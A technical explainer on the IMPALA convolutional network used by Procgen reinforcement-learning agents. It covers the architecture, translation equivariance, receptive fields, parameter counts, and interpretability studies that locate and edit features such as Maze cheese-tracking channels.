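# How the IMPALA convolutional network affects what can be read and edited in Procgen agents

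## The IMPALA network and the maps inside it

The IMPALA network is a convolutional neural network that turns an image of a video game into 256 numbers, which an agent uses to choose its next move. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *IMPALA* (2018) for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. It later became the usual image network for agents that play Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

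Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, keep studying these agents because most of the numbers inside the network sit on small grids that line up with the screen. For example, a grid may hold a high number at the spot where a piece of cheese lies in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) often changed where a maze agent went by overwriting one of 32,768 such numbers.

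### Procgen and three of its games

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 games for testing whether agents learn a skill or memorise the levels they train on. In every game, the agent receives a 64×64 RGB image at each time step and picks one of 15 actions. Some games need fewer actions. In Maze, for instance, the player only moves up, down, left or right, and the spare actions do nothing.

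The network has two outputs. One is a probability for each action, and the mapping from image to probabilities is the agent's policy. The other is a value estimate, a single number giving the predicted reward the agent will collect from this point on, with later reward counting slightly less. Training uses the value estimate, but afterward only the probabilities affect what the agent does.

The games that matter most for what follows are Maze, Heist and CoinRun. In Maze, the player is a mouse that has to reach the only piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 tiles, where a tile is one square of the game's grid. Every maze sits on the same 25×25 grid, with smaller mazes padded by wall, and each image shows the whole grid. Heist also takes place in a maze, but its goal is a gem behind a network of locks. The locks come in three colours, a key opens the lock of its own colour, and the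 keys the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. A Heist agent therefore has to collect several keys before it reaches the gem, the only object that gives a reward. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms.

CoinRun has two versions, so it is worth checking which one a paper used. The pre-Procgen version painted velocity information onto the image. The Procgen version leaves it out, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder. The change should affect agents without memory most, because a single frame does not show whether the player is rising or falling.

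### From pixels to actions

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's layout in full, and the open-source library duo_ai contains a re-implementation that specifies every kernel size and stride.

A convolutional layer stores its activations (the numbers it computes for a given image) in two-dimensional grids called channels. Each position in a grid is a cell. To compute one cell of a new channel, the layer takes the 3×3 patch around the same position in every incoming channel, multiplies each number in those patches by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The set of weights is called a kernel. Each new channel has its own kernel, which the layer applies at every position. For the first layer, the incoming channels are the red, green and blue values of the image.

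The network has 15 of these layers, in three blocks of five. Each block works as follows.

1. A 3×3 convolution sets the number of channels. In the basic version the first block goes from 3 to 16, the second from 16 to 32, and the third stays at 32. A border of zeros around the grid keeps its size the same.
2. A 3×3 max-pool with stride 2 shrinks the grid. It takes the largest number in each 3×3 window and moves two cells between one window and the next, so each side of the grid halves.
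3. Two residual blocks follow, each with two more 3×3 convolutions.

If $x$ is the stack of channels that enters a residual block, the output is

$$y = x + C_2(\mathrm{ReLU}(C_1(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))))$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two convolutions and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The "$x\,+$" is the residual connection. It helps anyone who wants to read the activations, because $x$ and $y$ have the same grid and the same channels. If a cell of some channel holds a high number on the way in, that number is still there on the way out, as one term of a sum, and the weights do not have to rebuild it. No ReLU comes after the addition, so the activations at this point can be negative as well as positive.

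The grids shrink from 64 cells a side to 32, then 16, then 8. After the third block and another ReLU, the network flattens the 32 channels, each an 8×8 grid, into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector is the input to a layer of 256 units, each with a separate weight for every entry. After a last ReLU, the 256 results go to two small linear layers called heads. The policy head produces 15 scores, which the softmax function converts into action probabilities, and the value head produces the value estimate. Because both heads use the same 256 numbers, editing an earlier channel can change the value estimate as well as the action probabilities.

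### The network and the training algorithm share a name

IMPALA stands for Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture, a training method that Espeholt and colleagues designed to spread training over many machines. Multiple actors play the game while a central learner adjusts the network's weights. Each actor copies the learner's latest policy, plays for a fixed number of steps, and sends the record to the learner through a queue. By the time the learner uses that record, its policy has usually changed, so the data come from a slightly outdated policy. A correction called V-trace compensates by weighting each recorded step by the ratio of the action's probability under the learner's current policy to its probability under the actor's policy, with a cap on the ratio.

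None of that depends on the architecture of the image network. The same paper ran the algorithm with two networks, a small one with two convolutional layers and a large one with 15. Procgen researchers use "IMPALA network" to mean the convolutional part of the large one, and most of them train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead. PPO gathers a batch of play with the current policy, then updates the weights several times on that batch. It clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to move the policy far based on one batch.

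Cobbe and colleagues made PPO with this network the default for Procgen. They judged it a reasonable balance between performance and compute requirements, and reported that a smaller, older convolutional network almost completely failed to train on the suite.

They also left out memory. In Espeholt's agents an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one time step to the next, stood between the image network and the two outputs. The Procgen default has no LSTM, and it does not stack several frames into one input either. Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard games to need little or no memory, and found that policies with a recurrent layer did about as well as policies without one. (Several games, Maze and Heist among them, have special variants that do require it.)

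This makes the agent much simpler to interpret. Its action probabilities depend only on the current image, so any information the network uses about the cheese's position must be in the activations that image produces. With an LSTM, some of that information could come from an earlier frame, and editing the current frame's channels might leave that part unchanged.

### Where the parameters are

Trumpp and colleagues count 626,256 parameters in the basic network for a 64×64 image, with 83.76% of them in the layer after flattening. A layer-by-layer sum reproduces both figures. A 3×3 convolution from $a$ channels to $b$ channels has $9ab + b$ parameters, and the layer after flattening has $2{,}048 \times 256 + 256 = 524{,}544$. The table shows the sum for the basic network and for one with four times as many channels.

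| Part of the network | Grid at its end | Channels, basic | Parameters, basic | Channels, 4× wide | Parameters, 4× wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 32×32 | 16 | 9,728 | 64 | 149,504 |
| Block 2 | 16×16 | 32 | 41,632 | 128 | 664,192 |
| Block 3 | 8×8 | 32 | 46,240 | 128 | 737,920 |
| 256-unit layer | none | none | 524,544 | none | 2,097,408 |
| Two heads | none | none | 4,112 | none | 4,112 |
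| Total | | | 626,256 | | 3,653,136 |

All the maps in the basic network come from 97,600 parameters, under a sixth of the total. Cobbe and colleagues trained versions with the channel counts multiplied by 1, 2 and 4, and reported that the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the multiplier. That is right for the convolutions, but the layer after flattening grows only in proportion to the multiplier, because its output stays at 256 units. Since that layer starts out so large, the total grows more slowly than the square, from 626,256 to 1,441,680 to 3,653,136. In the widest version, the layer's share of the total falls to about 57%.

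The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied uses a wide version of the network. They report 128 channels of 16×16 cells in the second block, compared with 32 channels in the basic network, which gives the 32,768 activations. They also report 3.5 million parameters, while the table gives 3.65 million. The heads are too small to explain the gap, with only 4,112 parameters between them. Perhaps someone counted in units of 2²⁰ (1,048,576), which would turn 3,653,136 into 3.48 "million". The discrepancy doesn't affect their results, but for rebuilding the agent, its training code is a more reliable source of layer widths than the rounded total.

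### Why a marker moves when the picture moves

The grids line up with the screen because of a property called translation equivariance: if the input shifts, the activations shift by the corresponding amount. Write $x$ for an image, $S_n x$ for the same image moved $n$ pixels to the right, and $A_c(x)[i,j]$ for the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a 16×16 grid. Then, away from the edges,

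$$A_c(S_{4k}\,x)[i,j] = A_c(x)[i,\,j-k]$$

for any whole number $k$. Move the picture 4 pixels to the right and every number on the grid moves one cell to the right. Move it 8 pixels and they move two cells. Vertical shifts work the same way.

This happens because a convolution applies the same kernel at every position. In the small grid example below, a kernel passes over an image whose only object is a pair of 1s, and then over the same image with the object moved two columns to the right.

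```
kernel      image              output

0 1 0       0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 0 0 0 0
1 2 1       0 1 1 0 0 0 0      1 3 3 1 0 0 0
0 1 0       0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 1 1 0 0 0 0

            0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1 0 0
            0 0 0 1 1 0 0      0 0 1 3 3 1 0
            0 0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1 0 0
```

The first 3 in the upper output is the sum of the object's left half, multiplied by the kernel's centre weight of 2, and its right half, multiplied by the neighbouring weight of 1. The same sum appears two columns later in the lower output because the object has moved two columns and the kernel applies the same weights there. If the layer used different weights for the right half of the image, say twice as large, the lower output would have 6s where the upper one has 3s, so the pattern would change as well as move.

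For a single row, the convolution's output at position $j$ is $\sum_u w[u]\,x[j+u]$. Shifting the input by $k$ cells replaces $x[j]$ with $x[j-k]$, so the output becomes $\sum_u w[u]\,x[j-k+u]$, which is the old output at position $j-k$. The output shifts with the input because the weight $w[u]$ does not depend on $j$. ReLU and the residual addition treat each cell separately, so they preserve this shift.

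The factor of 4 comes from max-pooling. Pooling the middle row of the upper output, 1 3 3 1 0 0 0, with windows three cells wide, centred on every second cell, gives 3 3 1 0. If the row moves two cells to the right, the result is 0 3 3 1, which is the first result moved by one cell. If the row moves by only one cell, the result is 1 3 3 0, which is not a shifted copy of 3 3 1 0. The output of one pooling layer therefore shifts exactly only when its input moves in steps of two cells. Because there are two pooling layers between the image and the 16×16 grids, the image must move in steps of four pixels. Smaller shifts still move a marker roughly the right way, though its shape and height may change. The zeros around the border also cause deviations from an exact shift, which matter more near the edge of the screen.

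Equivariance differs from translation invariance, in which the output stays the same when the input shifts: $g(S_n x) = g(x)$. The average of all 21 numbers is 12/21 in both outputs above, so it is an (almost) invariant quantity. It could be used to detect that the object is somewhere in the picture, but not to locate it. A whole maze policy should not be invariant, because it should pick different actions for cheese on the left and cheese on the right. The IMPALA network has no averaging step before its 256-unit layer, and flattening preserves the position of every cell, though the layer applies different weights to each.

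Equivariance holds for any weights, including random ones before training. It guarantees that if a channel responds to cheese in one part of the screen, it will respond in much the same way elsewhere, but training determines whether any channel responds to cheese at all. The formula also only describes a shift of the whole picture. When researchers move the cheese but leave the walls in place, the cheese has new surroundings, and that alone can change the channel's response.

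### Reading one cell

To read a location from a channel, or later to edit one, a researcher has to convert tiles into cells. Mini and colleagues used a linear mapping between the 16×16 grid of activations and the 25×25 grid of tiles. The image is 64 pixels wide and shows 25 tiles, so a tile is 64/25 = 2.56 pixels wide. Cells on the 16×16 grid are 4 pixels apart. For a tile in column $t$, counting from 0, the matching cell is

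$$\left\lfloor (t + 0.5) \times \tfrac{16}{25} \right\rfloor$$

where the half picks out the middle of the tile and the brackets round down. Suppose the cheese is in column 18. Then 18.5 × 0.64 = 11.84, and the cheese falls in cell 11. Rows work the same way, with one trap: Mini and colleagues put the origin of the game grid at the bottom left, while image arrays normally count rows from the top. With a bottom-left origin, row 18 of the maze is row 6 of the image, and it lands in row 4 of the activation grid.

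Each cell is 1.56 tiles wide, so of the 16 cells across, nine cover two columns of tiles and seven cover one. Columns 17 and 18 both fall in cell 11, for example, so a high number there could come from either column. A step of one tile is 0.64 of a cell, and the shortest move that equals a whole number of cells is 25 tiles, the full width of the maze. The equivariance formula is therefore only approximate for cheese that moves from tile to tile.

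It is also uncertain which cell should be highest. In duo_ai's version of the network, the padding in the pooling layers centres cell $i$ on pixel $4i$, so cell 11 is centred on pixel 44 and cell 12 on pixel 48. The cheese in column 18 covers roughly pixels 46 to 48, which is closer to the centre of cell 12, even though the linear mapping assigns it to cell 11. Pooling also blurs the position slightly, because neighbouring windows overlap by one cell and a single high number in the overlap appears in both results. A trained kernel can also be lopsided, so that its response appears one cell to the side of the object. A sensible check is to draw the cheese at several known tiles, see which cell of the channel responds, and correct the conversion if there is a constant offset.

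A cell also depends on far more of the screen than the patch it represents. The region of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. Each operation with a 3×3 window increases the field's width and height by twice the pixel spacing between the operation's input cells.

- In block 1, the first convolution widens the field from 1 pixel to 3 and the pooling layer widens it to 5. Cells are now 2 pixels apart, so each of the four convolutions in the residual blocks adds 4 pixels, which makes 21.
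- In block 2, the convolution and the pooling layer add 4 pixels each, which makes 29. Cells are now 4 pixels apart, and the two convolutions of the first residual block add 8 each, which makes 45.

Mini and colleagues worked mostly with the activations after the first residual block of block 2, where a cell can thus depend on 45×45 pixels, or about 17.6 tiles a side in a maze 25 tiles wide. Cell 11, which corresponds to the cheese in column 18, depends on pixels 22 to 66 horizontally. The screen ends at pixel 63, so everything from tile column 8 to the right-hand edge can influence the cell. This range is an upper limit, because pixels near the centre reach the cell by many more routes through the layers than pixels at the rim, and training may have left the outer weights with little effect. Still, a value in cell 11 that looks like a marker for cheese could also vary with the walls a few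 tiles away, and a plot of the channel for one maze will not show whether it does.

Deeper layers have coarser grids, but each cell draws on more of the image. At the end of block 1, the cells are 2 pixels apart, which is finer than the tiles, and each draws on a square about 8 tiles on a side. By the end of block 3, the cells are 8 pixels apart, a little over three tiles, and the receptive field is 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the screen. Each of the 64 cells in the 8×8 grid can then depend on every pixel in the image, so the architecture no longer forces the value at a position to represent what is drawn there.

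## Choosing the network and the training levels

By the last block of the IMPALA network, a single cell can depend on the whole screen, so an analyst may prefer to train a new network that keeps objects more separate and is easier to read. This can save a lot of work. However, results from the standard network apply directly to the agents other researchers use, while an analyst who trains a new network still needs someone to check whether the standard one solves the game in the same way.

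In *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, part of his series on concrete open problems, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda advises beginners to train and interpret the smallest model that works. He holds this view weakly, because small language models have generally been easier to interpret than large ones, while small image models have been harder.

### A shorter network without residual connections

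In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues simplified the IMPALA network for an agent that played the pre-Procgen version of CoinRun. Their network has five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, followed by three dense (fully connected) layers. The first convolution has 7×7 kernels and 16 channels, and the other four have 5×5 kernels and 32 channels. Pooling layers follow 1a, 2b, 3a and 4a.

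The team wanted to aid interpretability without noticeably reducing performance, and gave a reason for each change.

- They used fewer convolutions and more dense layers to allow for more non-visual processing.
- They removed the residual connections so that information has to flow through every layer. In the standard network, a marker can bypass a pair of convolutions along the addition path.
- They made the pooling windows as wide as the step between them (2×2 windows with stride 2) to avoid "gradient gridding". The standard network's 3×3 windows overlap, so some cells belong to one window, some to two and some to four. Cells in more windows can collect more of the gradient, which leaves a grid pattern that has nothing to do with the picture.
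- They replaced max-pooling with L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum (or mean) of the squares in each window, because its gradients are more continuous. For a window holding 3, 4, 0 and 0, max-pooling gives 4, and only the cell with the 4 affects the result. L2 pooling gives 5 (using the sum), and a small change in either the 3 or the 4 changes it.

The pooling changes matter because the team used gradients to estimate how much each activation raised or lowered the value estimate. The changes would be less useful to someone who only looks at the channels or overwrites a cell.

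Hilton and colleagues thought that reducing the number of convolutions made the most difference. The features that identified objects were then concentrated in one layer, 2b, rather than spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to read, as they had been in a deeper network. This is the team's impression from building the networks, and they did not report a comparison that changed one thing at a time, so it is hard to say how much removing the residual connections contributed.

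Hilton and colleagues also describe the change as going from 12 convolutional layers to 5, whereas Espeholt and colleagues count 15 in the original. Perhaps Hilton and colleagues counted only the 12 in the residual blocks and left out the one at the start of each of the three main blocks.

Each cell in the shorter network depends on a smaller part of the image. By the same receptive-field calculation as before, a cell in layer 2b depends on at most 24×24 pixels, compared with 45×45 in the layer that Mini and colleagues studied. But the shorter network's five convolutions have almost as many parameters as the 15 in the basic IMPALA network (92,096 compared with 97,600), because a 5×5 kernel has almost three times as many weights as a 3×3 one.

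To train the smaller network, the team doubled both the number of workers and the number of game copies each worker ran, which seemed necessary to reach the same performance. After about 2 billion time steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

Mini and colleagues found channels that marked the cheese's location in a 15-layer network with residual connections. A shallow network without them may be convenient, but it isn't necessary for finding location features.

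Papers often call all of these networks "IMPALA", so some well-known results on "IMPALA agents" come from a network without the residual design. These include Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun results and the Heist results in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis. The summary notes that a full-size IMPALA network might develop a different strategy for the same game. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) uses a third design, which keeps the residual connections but has a single convolutional step in each residual block.

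### How many levels the agent trains on

Hilton and colleagues also tested how the number of training levels affects what people can read in the network. They kept the simplified architecture fixed and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, with two training runs for each number. They then used a factorisation method to pick out eight features from each trained network. Two researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, independently scored whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

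The table gives the percentage of unseen levels each agent completed, followed by the percentage of its features that each researcher judged interpretable. The last column is the mean of the four scores.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, run 1 / run 2 | Researcher 1, run 1 / run 2 | Researcher 2, run 1 / run 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81 / 64.13 | 52.5 / 15 | 8.75 / 3.75 | 20.0 |
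| 300 | 66.95 / 67.64 | 22.5 / 13.75 | 8.75 / 6.25 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.93 / 73.46 | 11.25 / 15 | 10 / 21.25 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 89.87 / 90.36 | 45 / 23.75 | 26.25 / 45 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.53 / 97.44 | 90 / 53.75 | 56.25 / 72.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.66 / 98.89 | 75 / 90 | 90 / 83.75 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.25 / 99.35 | 91.25 / 96.25 | 70 / 77.5 | 83.8 |

Training performance alone would not have revealed the difference between the 14 agents, because all of them completed more than 99% of their training levels. The agents trained on 100 levels failed more than a third of new ones. In one of these agents, the value estimate rose smoothly through the level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. A similar problem occurs in the game Sonic, where clouds move backward as the character runs forward, so a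 network can use them to track progress.

The scores are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, the first researcher gave 52.5% and the second 8.75%. Without the higher score, the mean for 100 levels would be about 9%, and the apparent dip at 300 levels would disappear. The researchers probably marked each of the eight features in tenths, because every score is a multiple of 1.25%, or one eightieth. Yes-or-no judgements couldn't produce a score like 8.75%.

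Hilton and colleagues called their results primarily illustrative because of two flaws in their method. They could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value estimate looked, so the blinding was incomplete. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which introduced some selection bias.

Under the scoring rule, a feature that reliably tracked a background object could lose marks because the background shouldn't affect the value estimate, even if it was obvious what the feature tracked. The scores therefore combine how readable a feature is with how useful it is for playing well.

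Even so, noise is unlikely to explain the trend. The lowest of the 12 scores for networks trained on at least 10,000 levels is 53.75%, and the highest of the 12 for networks trained on at most 1,000 levels is 52.5%. All of these networks had the same convolutions, and so the same translation equivariance. This means convolution alone can't be enough to produce readable object features.

Convolution gives a network some structure before training. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared an untrained convolutional network with a trained one and found that simple image properties such as colour easily predicted the untrained units' activity, while image labels predicted the trained units better. In Maze, an untrained channel that happens to respond to the cheese's colour could look like a cheese detector, so it makes sense to also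 run the analysis used on the trained network on one with random weights.

The number of levels also affects which agents are worth studying. Procgen experiments often train on a fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, and Cobbe and colleagues used 500 to measure generalization. In the CoinRun experiment, networks trained on that many levels had few readable features. The number of levels needed for readable features may differ in other games, but an analyst who downloads a trained agent should check how many levels it was trained on.

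Cobbe and colleagues also tried a harsher restriction, in which every episode started at the first level of a fixed sequence and ended at the first failure. Agents rarely got past the 20th level. They learned to play the early levels competently, but tests on random levels showed they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The choice of levels can also limit the choice of network. The Heist thesis used unlimited levels because the simplified network couldn't learn the game from the usual 200 to 500, although the full IMPALA network could. Hilton and colleagues' version of the simplified network mastered 100 CoinRun levels, so this weakness isn't general. In Heist, however, it would prevent a fair comparison of the two networks on a small set of levels.

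### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed an explanation they called the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

The "only if" half assumes that a feature has to be fairly general before a person can understand it. If an agent sees few levels, memorising them works just as well as learning to recognise a saw anywhere, so training doesn't favour the general feature. The team meant the "if" half more loosely, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. For example, an agent trained with randomly coloured clouds might never develop a readable cloud feature if clouds don't affect the reward.

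Their CoinRun agent fits this pattern. The game randomises the layout of objects, and layer 2b had readable features for object locations. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier features seemed to be mostly memorised colour combinations. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later features were mixtures of objects that the team found hard to decipher.

One of their own experiments fits the diversity hypothesis less well. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen unit, a method that works on networks trained on photographs. Beyond the first layer, they got only featureless clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites made no noticeable difference, although more varied graphics should have helped if a lack of visual variety was the cause. The team suggested that diversity might have to be judged relative to what the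 task requires, since an agent could still solve CoinRun by spotting small configurations of pixels. They considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The level experiment can't separate the effects of diversity and generalization either, because both increased with the number of levels. However, between 100 and 1,000 levels, the completion rate on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 74%, while the interpretability scores showed no clear increase.

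*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) is perhaps the closest later test, though it uses toy networks that don't play games. Two members of the team had also worked on the CoinRun study. Their network compresses 10,000 input features into as few as two numbers, then tries to reconstruct the input. With a small training set, the individual training examples form a polygon in the two-dimensional space, while the features show no clear pattern. With a large set, five of the features form a pentagon and the network mostly ignores the others. At sizes in between, neither the examples nor the features form a clear shape.

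Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern. Jermyn saw the general features appear at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000 and couldn't find the reason for the difference. He also found that, at least in the smallest networks, the switch came once the training set contained each feature roughly 10 times. That number can't carry over directly to CoinRun, because a hundred levels already contain a hundred coins and the networks trained on them still had few readable features.

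Jermyn's work also bears on whether memorised features remain when the training data are diverse, a question Hilton and colleagues left open. He trained a toy network on 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network represented the repeated example and four general features, but lost the fifth. If game agents behave similarly, a network with many readable features could still contain memorised ones that the usual methods miss.

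Larger datasets don't keep making networks easier to read. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked more than 1,900 people to judge 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were natural images, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on networks trained on 400 million images than on similar ones trained on 1 million.

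This doesn't contradict the diversity hypothesis, because a million photographs may already be diverse enough, just as the CoinRun scores levelled off after 30,000 levels. The networks with 400 million images also learned a different task, matching pictures with captions instead of sorting them into categories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

Training data can also affect interpretability when behaviour stays the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to have odd habits. When the researchers held the habit, its strength and the training method fixed, models trained on synthetically regenerated data were consistently harder to interpret. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of data diversity, but it is another reason not to assume that agents that play equally well are equally easy to interpret.

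### Replacing the ReLU with a multiplication

Oozeer and colleagues tried to make the weights themselves easier to analyse. Their network, Bimpala, replaces each convolution followed by a ReLU with two convolutions whose outputs it multiplies together. It changes the 256-unit dense layer in the same way.

The ReLU causes trouble because it makes the effect of a weight depend on the input. A small change to one weight changes the output only when the weighted sum for a patch is positive. Multiplication doesn't have this cutoff, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) used this property to rewrite dense layers exactly as tables of interactions between inputs. Oozeer and colleagues adapted the method to convolutions.

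Let $p$ be the list of all the numbers in a 3×3 patch across every incoming channel, and let $u$ and $v$ be the two kernels for one output channel. Leaving out the constants, the output is

$$(u\cdot p)(v\cdot p) = p^\top B\,p = \sum_k \lambda_k (f_k\cdot p)^2, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv^\top + vu^\top)$$

The matrix $B$ lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $f_k$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Each eigenvector has the shape of a kernel, so Oozeer and colleagues call it an eigenfilter. The output is the sum of the squared dot products of the patch with each eigenfilter, weighted by $\lambda_k$. A match therefore raises the output if $\lambda_k$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda_k$ is negative.

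Suppose the patch has only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the kernels are $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The output is $ab$, which equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2$$

One eigenfilter measures what the two inputs have in common, and the other subtracts an amount that depends on their difference. A single output channel has at most two eigenfilters with nonzero eigenvalues because $B$ is built from only two kernels, but a weighted combination of channels can have many more.

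To link these filters to a concept such as cheese, Oozeer and colleagues suggest the following steps.

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect the concept from a layer's activations. The probe has one weight for every cell of every channel.
2. Arrange its weights in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each cell, then apply singular value decomposition. This splits the table into components, each consisting of a combination of channels and a map of cells, ordered by how much of the probe they account for.
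3. Take the leading combinations of channels and find the eigenfilters of the preceding bilinear convolution that write to them.

They applied this to a Maze agent, using 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) and 2,000 with no cheese. The probes had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 99.88% or 100% on the outputs of the residual blocks. The probe on the first convolution already scored 99.88%, so the task was easy. The scores also don't show that the probes detect cheese at a particular location, because none of the mazes had cheese elsewhere. A probe that responded to cheese anywhere could have done just as well.

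Inside the residual blocks, probe scores on the output of the bilinear convolution alone, before the block adds its input back, ranged from 0% to 69%. Always answering "cheese" would score about 67% on this dataset. The cheese signal therefore seems to travel mainly along the residual connections, which Hilton and colleagues removed. But the very low scores may partly reflect probes that failed to train, since a probe that never answers "cheese" scores zero.

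The probe's leading component explained 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%, so the probe did not reduce to a single channel pattern. For the leading component, the strongest positive eigenfilter in the second bilinear convolution responded to various patterns but most strongly to the cheese. The strongest negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other patterns but not to the cheese, so together the two acted as a cheese detector.

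Oozeer and colleagues then removed eigenfilters and let the agent play 20 fixed mazes, with a limit of 200 steps. The agent failed when they removed every eigenfilter from all the convolutions. When they kept one for each output channel, it reached the cheese but made some wrong moves. Keeping two restored full performance, which follows from the algebra because each channel has at most two. More surprisingly, the agent still solved nearly all of its mazes when they kept only the strongest eigenvector for each action in the dense layer, even though many eigenvectors there affected each action.

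In Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball, Bimpala performed as well as a similar network with ReLUs, sometimes better, and often learned faster, but its value estimates explained less of the variation in reward. The comparison used the easy version of each game and a simplified ReLU network, so it doesn't show how Bimpala would perform against the standard 15-layer network. A bilinear convolution also has two kernels instead of one, and the extra parameters may account for some of the faster learning.

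The decomposition is exact for a single layer, but Oozeer and colleagues found the eigenfilters hard to interpret from the weights alone, and the images that activated an eigenvector most strongly tended to be uninformative. They needed the probe to decide which combinations of channels to examine. They also left max-pooling in the network and did not trace interactions across several layers, so the method can identify which filters write a cheese signal in one layer, but not how the agent uses that signal to choose a route.

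## Finding the channels that encode an object's location

In the standard network, an analyst can often start by moving an object on the screen and watching which channels change, without using a probe. Factorisation and probes can also find features spread over several channels, but they need more data and assume more about the network.

### Moving one object

The simplest search requires only a trained agent and a level editor. In a maze level, the analyst places the cheese in one tile, runs the network, and saves every channel's activations. The analyst then moves the cheese, leaves the walls and the mouse where they are, and runs the network again. A channel that marks the cheese will have a high activation that moves with the cheese. This method works only if the analyst already knows which object to look for and at least one channel responds to it clearly enough to see.

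Mini and colleagues built a maze editor that showed every channel's activations updating as they changed the maze. They had already identified the channels the cheese affected by comparing activations with and without cheese in the same maze. One of the team, Peli Grietzer, looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the agent became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese. He saw no other effect on its behaviour across dozens of mazes.

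Mini and colleagues inspected all 128 channels after the first residual block of block 2 by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. The agent had trained on 100,000 levels, and the CoinRun networks trained on that many levels also had readable features.

During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 tiles of the maze, but channel 55 also marked it elsewhere, as translation equivariance would suggest.

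The team identified the 11 channels by eye, without a numerical threshold. A more repeatable test would place the cheese on many tiles, record the cell with the highest activation in each channel, and count how often that cell matches the cheese's position. It should also use mazes with different walls, because nearby walls can affect a cell's activation.

The negative values are harder to interpret. The next residual block starts with a ReLU that sets them to zero, but the addition path carries them past that block to the first convolution of block 3. They could therefore still affect the agent's choice, although Mini and colleagues think channel 55 affects it mainly through its positive values.

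### Factorising activations

An analyst who doesn't know which objects matter can look for patterns that recur in the activations. The team that simplified the IMPALA network for CoinRun did this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers using a few patterns. They took a few thousand frames, spaced out over the agent's play, and ran them through the network. Their matrix for layer 2b had one row for each cell of each frame and one column for each channel, as in this example with made-up numbers:

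```
                       channel 1   channel 2   ...   channel 32
frame 1, cell (0,0)       0.0         0.3      ...      0.0
frame 1, cell (0,1)       0.0         2.1      ...      0.1
...
frame 2, cell (0,0)       1.7         0.0      ...      0.0
```

If padding keeps the layer's grid at 32×32 cells, 2,000 frames give about 2 million rows. NMF then looks for two smaller non-negative matrices whose product is close to the original:

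$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, defined by a weight for each of the 32 channels. Each column of $W$ gives the strength of one feature in every cell of every frame. Arranging a column's entries for one frame back into a grid gives a map of where that feature occurs.

No column of $M$ records position, so the factorisation treats rows from all parts of the screen alike. This assumes that the same channel values mean the same thing at every position. The assumption is plausible because the same convolution kernels produce every row, but it can fail. For example, the team's coin feature also responded to the velocity marker in the top left of the screen.

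The CoinRun team's convolutional layers end in a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. In the standard IMPALA network, the sums after a residual block can be negative, so factorising them takes an extra step. An analyst could factorise the activations after the next ReLU instead, or put the positive and negative parts in separate columns.

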